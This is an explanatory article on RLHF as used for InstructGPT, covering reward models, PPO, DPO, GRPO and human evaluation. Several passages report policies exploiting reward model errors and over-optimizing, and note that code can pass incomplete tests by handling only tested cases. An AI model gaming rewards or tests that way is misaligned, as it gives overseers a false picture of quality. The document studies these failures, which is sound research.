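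InstructGPT's reward model predicted labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement among the labelers limited its accuracy, because no model can predict a choice that depends on who makes it. They agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, that agreement rate would mean that each labeler sided with the majority about 84% of the time. A perfect reward model, which always picked the majority's favorite, would then score 84%, about 12 points higher than InstructGPT's.

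Assuming that all pairs are equally difficult gives the highest ceiling on model accuracy that fits the agreement rate. At the other extreme, if labelers were unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two labelers would still agree 72.6% of the time: on all of the first group and half of the second. A perfect model would also be right only 72.6% of the time, so 72.4% would be almost as good as possible. The true ceiling is somewhere between these extremes, but the published figures aren't enough to locate it because OpenAI had most comparisons labeled only once.

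More recent results also point to disagreement among people as a large part of the problem. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tested models that write out a judgment before choosing a response, including several leading models of 2025. On two datasets of human preferences, the best model reached 79.9% on HelpSteer3, and none reached 70% on PPE-Preference. Many of the same models scored above 90% on RewardBench 2, where the better response is usually better for a checkable reason, such as a correct answer to a math problem. The datasets differ from OpenAI's, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but these models are far more capable than a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 and predict people's preferences only modestly better, if at all.

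Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the gap between scores. If the gap implies a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, they should prefer it in about 73% of such pairs, a property called calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) checked this for reward models listed on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, though a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

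### What one number leaves out

Suppose 60% of labelers always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The best-fitting gap between the scores of a short answer and a long one is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The gap is the same if every labeler instead picks the short answer 60% of the time. The scores therefore don't show whether labelers disagree with each other or are each undecided, and in both cases training the model to maximize the score favors short answers for everybody.

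More pairwise comparisons would not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the different types of people who made them, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. InstructGPT's labelers produced such rankings, but the loss splits them into pairs and does not account for who made them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggest that one might want to give a minority group's preferences more weight when text mainly affects that group.

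Majority preferences can be circular. Suppose one labeler ranks three responses X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three labelers prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can represent this, because X would have to score higher than itself. The Bradley-Terry model fits these rankings best by giving all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50% preference for each pair even though the labelers split two to one.

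Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving exact ties aside, scores can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. It is harder to say how often cycles occur. With three responses, a simulation over all possible mixes of opinion found cycles in about 6%. With many responses, Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle somewhere is nearly certain, provided that people rank independently and no response is overwhelmingly more popular than another. Assuming that condition seems to overstate the chance of a cycle when a prompt has one right answer and many wrong ones. A cycle among mediocre responses also does little harm if one response beats them all.

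Even then, the response that beats all the others might not get the top score, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out. Suppose 41 of 100 labelers rank three responses Y, X, Z, another 10 rank them Y, Z, X, and the remaining 49 rank them X, Z, Y. A majority of 51 prefers Y to each alternative. But X wins 139 of its 200 comparisons and Y only 102, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives X the top score. Whether this is a fault is debatable. Y is the favorite of 51 people but the last choice of the other 49, and a company with a single chatbot for everyone might well prefer X as a compromise.

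The score can only reflect what labelers noticed, which is its most important limit for a system people ask about facts. OpenAI generally told labelers to skip comparisons for which they lacked the expertise, which helps when they recognize that they lack it. If a labeler ranks a confident, well-written answer first even though it gives the wrong year for a treaty, that ranking enters the dataset just as a correct one would. A reward model that matched labelers perfectly would reproduce the error.

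### Whether accuracy predicts a better chatbot

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, but its purpose is to train another model. Until recently, there was little systematic evidence on how closely a reward model's accuracy is related to the performance of the model it trains.

A reward model's benchmark score is closely related to its performance when it only has to choose between responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and software keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without any further training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's score on their benchmark and the quality of the responses it selected.

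With PPO, the method OpenAI used, the relationship between a reward model's benchmark score and the trained model's performance mostly disappeared. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little because they were built from a different fine-tuned model than the one being trained, even when the two shared a base model.

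A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether it ranks responses in the right order, but reinforcement learning also needs clear differences between their scores. If a reward model scores a language model's typical responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order may be right, but the language model has almost nothing to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the scores of likely responses vary little, however accurate they are. Over the same amount of training, a perfectly accurate reward model with deliberately small score differences improved a 2.8-billion-parameter language model less than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the language model's own outputs correctly. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where less accurate reward models were more prone to over-optimization, meaning their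 scores kept rising after real quality had stopped improving.

Where the reward model makes mistakes also matters. A wrong score for a response that the language model almost never writes has little effect. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that some mistakes even help. If a mediocre response is much more common than an excellent one, training can get stuck on the mediocre one for a long time, so a reward model that wrongly marks it down speeds up progress. They adjusted the accuracy measure so that it doesn't penalize errors that are probably harmless, then tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

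One weakness of these experiments is that Razin's and Shang's teams measured real quality mainly with another reward model, because asking people would have cost too much. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also relied mainly on a reward model for this. It found that three kinds of reward model performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but two of them quickly made the language model worse when used for PPO training.

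Lai and colleagues used standard tests of math, coding and conversation instead, and found a similar split. Two of their judging models scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. A language model trained with one kept improving, while a copy trained with the other collapsed, even as its reward went up. The difference was in the reasons the judges wrote. In one example, someone says they froze during a presentation, and a judge correctly picks the more sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. On HelpSteer3, the judge that led to the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other. Across all the judges used for training, accuracy correlated with the final results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a measure that also required sound reasons reached at least 0.92. These correlations come from a handful of judges,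 several of which the team had trained to give sound reasons, and another AI model decided which reasons were sound.

InstructGPT's reward model gave only a score, without reasons that anyone could check. If a sympathetic reply with bullet points scored high, the score didn't show whether the sympathy or the bullet points had raised it.

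## Fine-tuning the model against the reward score

OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. The "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. OpenAI also used PPO for ChatGPT, but published the training settings only for InstructGPT.

### One round of PPO

Each round starts with 512 prompts drawn at random from the 31,144 customer prompts for this stage. The policy, which begins as a copy of an SFT model, generates one response to each. It samples tokens according to their probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one, because an unusual response can't receive a reward unless the policy sometimes generates it.

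The reward model scores each finished response. The software then subtracts the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model give to the response, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

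Suppose a 40-token response scores 1.5, and the policy makes each of its tokens 1.2 times as likely as the SFT model does. The whole response is then $1.2^{40}$, or about 1,470, times as likely, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 7.3. Multiplying by OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02 gives a penalty of only 0.15, which leaves a reward of 1.35.

Stiennon and colleagues, who used the same penalty for summaries, say it discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of response and keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

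A reward of 1.35 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and disappointing for an easy one. PPO therefore uses the value model, a fourth network that starts as a copy of the reward model and predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in a response. The algorithm compares these predictions with what happens next to estimate each token's advantage, or how much better or worse things went than expected:

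$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

$V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$. $R_t$ is the reward at that token, which is minus the token's share of the KL penalty, plus the reward model's score if the token is the last one. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later surprises.

Suppose the prompt asks who built the Statue of Liberty (the numbers here are invented). The policy has written "The Statue of Liberty was built by", and the value model predicts a reward of 0.6. The next token is "Thomas", the start of "Thomas Edison", and the prediction drops to −0.4. Ignoring the tiny penalty, $\delta$ for that token is −1. If $\lambda$ is 0, the drop counts only against "Thomas". If $\lambda$ is 1, it counts equally against every token before it as well. With values in between, it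 counts less against tokens further back. This works only if the value model's prediction drops when the answer goes wrong, so training also adjusts the value model to improve its predictions.

### The clipped update

PPO now raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. These changes have to be small, because the advantages describe responses written by the policy at the start of the round, and each adjustment makes them a little more out of date.

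Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited the size of the change by maximizing a clipped objective:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_t$ means the average over tokens, and $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. OpenAI set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2.

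Suppose a token started the round with a probability of 0.10:

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises it further |
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers it |

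Raising a good token's probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further, and neither does lowering a bad token's probability below 0.08. In the last row, a bad token has become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens. Taking the minimum keeps the unclipped term here, so the algorithm can still lower that token's probability.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method without any limit averaged −0.39. The clip probably mattered less for InstructGPT, because OpenAI made only one pass over each batch, while PPO was designed to make several. OpenAI split that pass into eight updates of 64 responses each. Every ratio is exactly 1 before the first update, so the clip can only affect the other seven.

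The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy. The clip compares the policy with itself at the start of the round, so hundreds of small permitted steps could still add up to a large change. The KL penalty accounts for that accumulated change because it always compares the policy with the SFT model.

### The full objective and its settings

Early InstructGPT models trained with PPO did worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks. To repair this, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on:

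$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

The first average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second is over passages $z$ from GPT-3's training data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. For each group of 64 responses, the software calculates an adjustment from PPO, then one from next-token prediction, and applies their weighted sum. Ouyang and colleagues call this version PPO-ptx, and it is usually what they mean by InstructGPT.

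| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| KL coefficient, $\beta$ | 0.02 |
| Clip ratio, $\epsilon$ | 0.2 |
| Episodes (one prompt, one response, one score) | 256,000 |
| Episodes per batch | 512 |
| Pretraining coefficient, $\gamma$ | 27.8 |
| Pretraining examples per episode | 8 |

Training ran for 500 rounds, with 4,000 updates in total. Each prompt came up about eight times, and the policy also trained on about two million pretraining examples. The pretraining loss had a coefficient of 27.8, but it is in different units from the reward, so the coefficient doesn't show how much each one mattered. When the team tried a range of coefficients on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, values of 20 or more reversed the drops in benchmark performance. Raising the coefficient lowered the reward score somewhat, but labelers' ratings hardly changed.

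A stronger KL penalty also holds the policy back, but it did not eliminate the benchmark losses, and it sharply reduced the reward. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by dropping the pretraining term, measuring the penalty from GPT-3 itself and raising its coefficient as high as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. The losses probably persisted because the penalty compares the models only on responses to customers' prompts, so a skill that those prompts rarely require can weaken without increasing the penalty.

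### The ideal solution

Without the pretraining term, the best possible policy has a simple formula. For a single prompt, the policy has to choose a probability $\pi(y)$ for each response $y$ to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the score can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

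Now define a new distribution by multiplying each SFT probability by the exponential and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The term $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

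Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as an update of beliefs, with the SFT model as the starting point and the scores as new evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response (or shares it among those tied for first), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A user who asked for a poem about autumn would get the same poem every time.

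The formula also shows how weak OpenAI's penalty was. For two responses A and B,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(B)}\, e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose A scores 0.1 higher than B. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the exponent is 5, which multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^5$, or about 148. If the SFT model wrote A one-thirtieth as often as B, the ideal policy would write A about 5 times as often as B. Yet with a lead of 0.1, the reward model predicts only a 52.5% chance that a labeler prefers A. A lead of 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance, would multiply the odds by about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

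Real training stops far short of this. OpenAI ran a fixed number of rounds with small changes in each, and the policy sampled only about eight responses to each prompt over the whole run. The policy would probably never write a response that had a one-in-10,000 chance, so PPO could make that response more common only through what the policy learned from other responses.

PPO mainly changes how often the model writes things it could already write. A response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because the reward can only multiply that probability. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but many good responses are so improbable that the policy will never produce them during training.

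### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Optimizing against the reward model helps only as long as its scores track what people want. Over-optimization begins when the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

Stiennon and colleagues used summaries of Reddit posts to test what happens as a model is optimized further against a reward score. They trained several policies against an early reward model, varying the KL coefficient so that some stayed near the starting model and others moved far away. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but quality fell as optimization continued, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

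"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes samples from a policy that was optimized too far against its reward model. The policy's summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries about a broken fridge and an idle coworker contain the same misspellings, strings of question marks and pleas for help at the end. They still convey the gist of each post. The reward model had presumably learned to give higher scores for features such as mentioning the problem and asking for advice, and the policy combined them in a way that no summary in its training data did.

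Labelers' time is expensive, so this experiment could only sample the curve at a few points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold model, treated its scores as the true quality of a response, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. Since the gold model could score any response, they could track quality throughout the optimization.

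The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in gold score under reinforcement learning closely fits the formula

$$G(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they allowed more optimization before quality fell. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize sooner.

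Gao and colleagues describe two mechanisms, the first of which is ordinary noise. A policy that seeks high scores finds good responses, but also ones that the reward model happens to overrate. If the scoring errors vary as much as real quality does, and both follow a bell curve, only half of each gain in score is real. Noise of this kind would only slow the improvement, so they attribute the fall in real quality to a second mechanism, in which the policy produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher long after the added length has stopped helping. They had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

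Gao's experiment measures how a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but not how it can exploit the labelers' mistakes, which also matters for ChatGPT. The gold model is consistent and right by definition, while labelers can be fooled by an answer that only looks correct.

The team also tested the KL penalty and found that the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without it. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. Ouyang and colleagues, however, found that labelers rated InstructGPT poorly when the penalty's coefficient was 0 or 2 and highest when it was around 0.01 to 0.02. The two results are compatible because, if every run lasts 256,000 episodes, a policy without a penalty may go well past its peak, while one with a moderate penalty ends up near it. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on their particular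 settings.

A practitioner can't detect over-optimization from the reward score alone, because the score rises whether or not the outputs are improving. The usual approach is to save copies of the policy during training, record each one's KL divergence from the SFT model, and have people compare their outputs with those of a fixed baseline. If people's preference for the policy falls while the reward keeps rising, the best copy is an earlier one. A separate reward model that wasn't used in training can provide a cheaper check between rounds of human evaluation, though it may make the same mistakes as the first. Reading the outputs also helps, because stock phrases and growing length often appear before the averages change.

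The more lasting remedy is to collect new rankings of the current policy's outputs and train a new reward model on them. The phrases that the old reward model scored too highly then appear in the comparisons, where labelers can rank them low. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$. They did not test this. OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT through several iterations, which would have limited over-optimization in this way. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) instead combines several reward models, so that a response has to do more than exploit one model's errors to score well.

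### Alternatives to PPO

PPO takes a lot of compute and is awkward to run. It uses four networks at once (the policy, the SFT model, the reward model and the value model), and the policy has to generate new responses throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO. Several simpler methods use the same human judgments.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model itself unchanged and only picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. This moves the output distribution surprisingly little, by a KL divergence of at most

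$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.8 for 16 responses and about 10 for 60,000. The over-optimized Reddit policy had reached 250. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries about equally good, even though PPO had moved much further from the starting model. In Gao's experiments, PPO eventually reached a higher gold score. The main disadvantage of best-of-n is that the cost never ends. A chatbot that picked the best of 16 responses would have to write 16 for every message, which would be hard to justify for a free product with millions of users.

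Another option is to keep only the best samples and fine-tune the model to reproduce them. OpenAI trained some of its models this way under the name FeedME, using labelers' demonstrations and model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This method needs only ratings and the training method already used for demonstrations, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. If it worked perfectly on the model's own outputs, the new model would produce only responses rated 7, with their old probabilities scaled up proportionally to sum to 1. But responses rated 6 are left out of the data just like those rated 1, so training never directly discourages a particular mistake.

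Direct preference optimization (DPO) does learn from the rejected responses, without needing a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the ideal solution and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The total $Z$ is impossible to compute in practice, because it runs over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. Substituting the formula into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

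$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

As before, $w$ marks the response the labeler preferred and $l$ the other one. At the start of training, the policy and the SFT model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied preference is 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. The difference is then $0.1 \times \log 4$, or 0.14, and the implied preference rises to 53.5%. The loss keeps increasing this difference, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

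In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarizing and at answering single messages. But the basic version of DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it gets no feedback on the new responses the policy writes as it changes. It also can't use unlabeled prompts, such as the ones OpenAI used for PPO.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that DPO and similar methods followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline in quality.

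| Method | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model, value model, SFT model, constant sampling | Simplicity and low training cost |
| Best-of-n | Reward model, $n$ responses per request | Cheap responses once the model is in use |
| Fine-tuning on top-rated samples | Rated samples | Whatever the rejected samples could teach |
| DPO | Ranked pairs, SFT model | Feedback on new responses during training |

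### What laboratories use in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full training recipes for their current models, so the clearest evidence comes from open projects. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data and code for its Olmo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on preference data that includes the model's own responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards a program can check). *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps that order. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on about 200,000 pairs in the DPO stage and about 105,000 prompts in the final stage.

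In this recipe, preferences still shape the model through DPO, while reinforcement learning is mostly used for tasks with checkable answers. A program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known one, or runs the code the model writes against a set of tests. *PaperGym* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train models to reason after their initial training.

The algorithm has also changed. Olmo 3 uses a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a value model. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and judges each one against the rest of the group. If a model attempts a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard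 deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct responses an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This method still uses much of PPO. *WildTrace* (2026), which trained an Olmo 3 model with GRPO in groups of eight, kept the clip but set uneven limits of 0.2 for decreases in probability and 0.272 for increases. The KL penalty is often left out, as in Olmo 3's final stage and in DAPO, another recent method. Even without the penalty, Alibaba's Qwen team found in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) that a model trained with DAPO gave nearly the same next-token probabilities as its base model at more than 83% of positions in its solutions to competition math problems.

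Dropping the penalty makes sense when a program can check the answer. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar solutions, and it doesn't give credit for a confident tone. A program that tests code can still be exploited if its tests are incomplete, for instance by code that handles only the tested cases.

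A checkable reward also covers much less of what people want from a chatbot. It can test whether a proof reaches the right result, but not whether a beginner could follow it, and a story or a message of condolence has no correct answer to check. Written criteria can partly fill this gap, and *PaperGym* uses them to reward research plans. They make the reward easier to inspect, but when another language model judges whether a response meets them, the policy can again learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

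## Testing whether people prefer the result

A policy's reward score can rise while its answers get worse, so OpenAI tested whether the training had worked by having people compare the outputs. The results in this section are for InstructGPT, because OpenAI has not published a comparable evaluation of ChatGPT.

### The prompts and the raters

The main test used 3,196 prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labelers compared different models' outputs for the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues calculated how often the labelers preferred each model's output to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The researchers chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. Labelers also gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, as they had for the training data.

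Many of these raters had also produced the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT only because it matched their own tastes. The team therefore repeated the comparison with held-out labelers, the unscreened group who had produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least. GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt (the winning text from the team's prompt-writing contest), the SFT model did better again, and InstructGPT did best:

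| Model, 175 billion parameters | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Below the prompted version |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | Roughly 30% (estimate) |
| SFT | 50% by definition |
| InstructGPT | 73.4% (±2) |

Ouyang and colleagues show the two GPT-3 results only as points on a chart. The 30% is an estimate based on two other models that labelers gave similar quality scores, which had win rates of 26.8% and 29.8%. If the estimate is about right, demonstrations and reinforcement learning each added about 20 percentage points.

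In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3) and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4). The 85% figure is closer to what a user typing a plain request would notice, while the 71% figure better reflects what the training added for someone who already knew how to prompt GPT-3.

In the best-known result, labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. The chart compares the two by their win rates against the same SFT model. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more work on fine-tuning was a better investment than training larger models.

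The small model had not become more capable in general. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, it scored 55%, while the large GPT-3 scored 78%. Customers mostly wanted the model to write text or suggest ideas, and a weaker model that attempts these tasks can be more useful than a stronger one that continues the prompt.

The answers to the yes-or-no questions support this explanation. InstructGPT attempted the right task and followed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. According to OpenAI's announcement, labelers judged 90% of its outputs appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88% for the SFT models and 81% for GPT-3.

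### Models trained on public tasks

OpenAI could have avoided much of the labeling by using existing data. FLAN and T0 are large collections of public research datasets, covering tasks such as classification and question answering, with an instruction added to each task. The team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each collection, using about 900,000 examples, or 70 times as many as its own demonstration data contained.

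Labelers thought the GPT-3 models fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets were better than plain GPT-3 and about as good as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. But they preferred the SFT model to both fine-tuned models, and they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (±4 percentage points for each).

Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations for why people preferred InstructGPT to models trained on public datasets. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, and most of the rest was open-ended writing. Second, it is hard for public datasets to cover the variety of requests that real users make. The comparison favored InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same service as most of its training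 prompts. Testing on those prompts was reasonable for a company serving those customers, but the result doesn't establish that OpenAI's data was better for every purpose.

These results also show that the win rates don't fit a single scale. InstructGPT beat the SFT model with odds of about 2.8 to 1, and the SFT model beat the FLAN model with odds of about 2.4 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model with odds of 6.5 to 1, or 87% of the time, well above the 78% that the team measured. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the assumption of a single scale also fails for votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The order of OpenAI's models is therefore more certain than the distances between them.

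### Invented facts and popular myths

Answers to closed-domain prompts should use only information in the prompt. On these prompts, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. In one of the paper's samples, the task was to write a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 continued the recipe and gave a baking time. InstructGPT wrote a list that included a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, although the recipe gave no amount for either.

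The SFT models made up information less often than InstructGPT. OpenAI's announcement gives rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the SFT models and 17% for InstructGPT, averaged over model sizes. It doesn't explain why InstructGPT's rate is lower than in the paper. Most of the improvement came with the demonstrations, and the model trained on rankings did worse on this measure, even though people preferred its outputs. The SFT models may have done better partly because the demonstrations were short, and a short answer has less room for made-up information. Only about 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain, so the rates come from a few hundred prompts at most.

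TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that test whether models repeat popular myths, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. An automatic scorer rated 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 69% of InstructGPT's. Human raters found only a small improvement, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. An early version of the paper said InstructGPT gave true and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues changed this to "more often" in the conference version. They thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

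### Toxicity, bias and harmful requests

To test for toxic language, the team gave the models the beginnings of 5,000 sentences, many of them offensive, and had an automatic scorer rate the continuations. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher is more toxic:

| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
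| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

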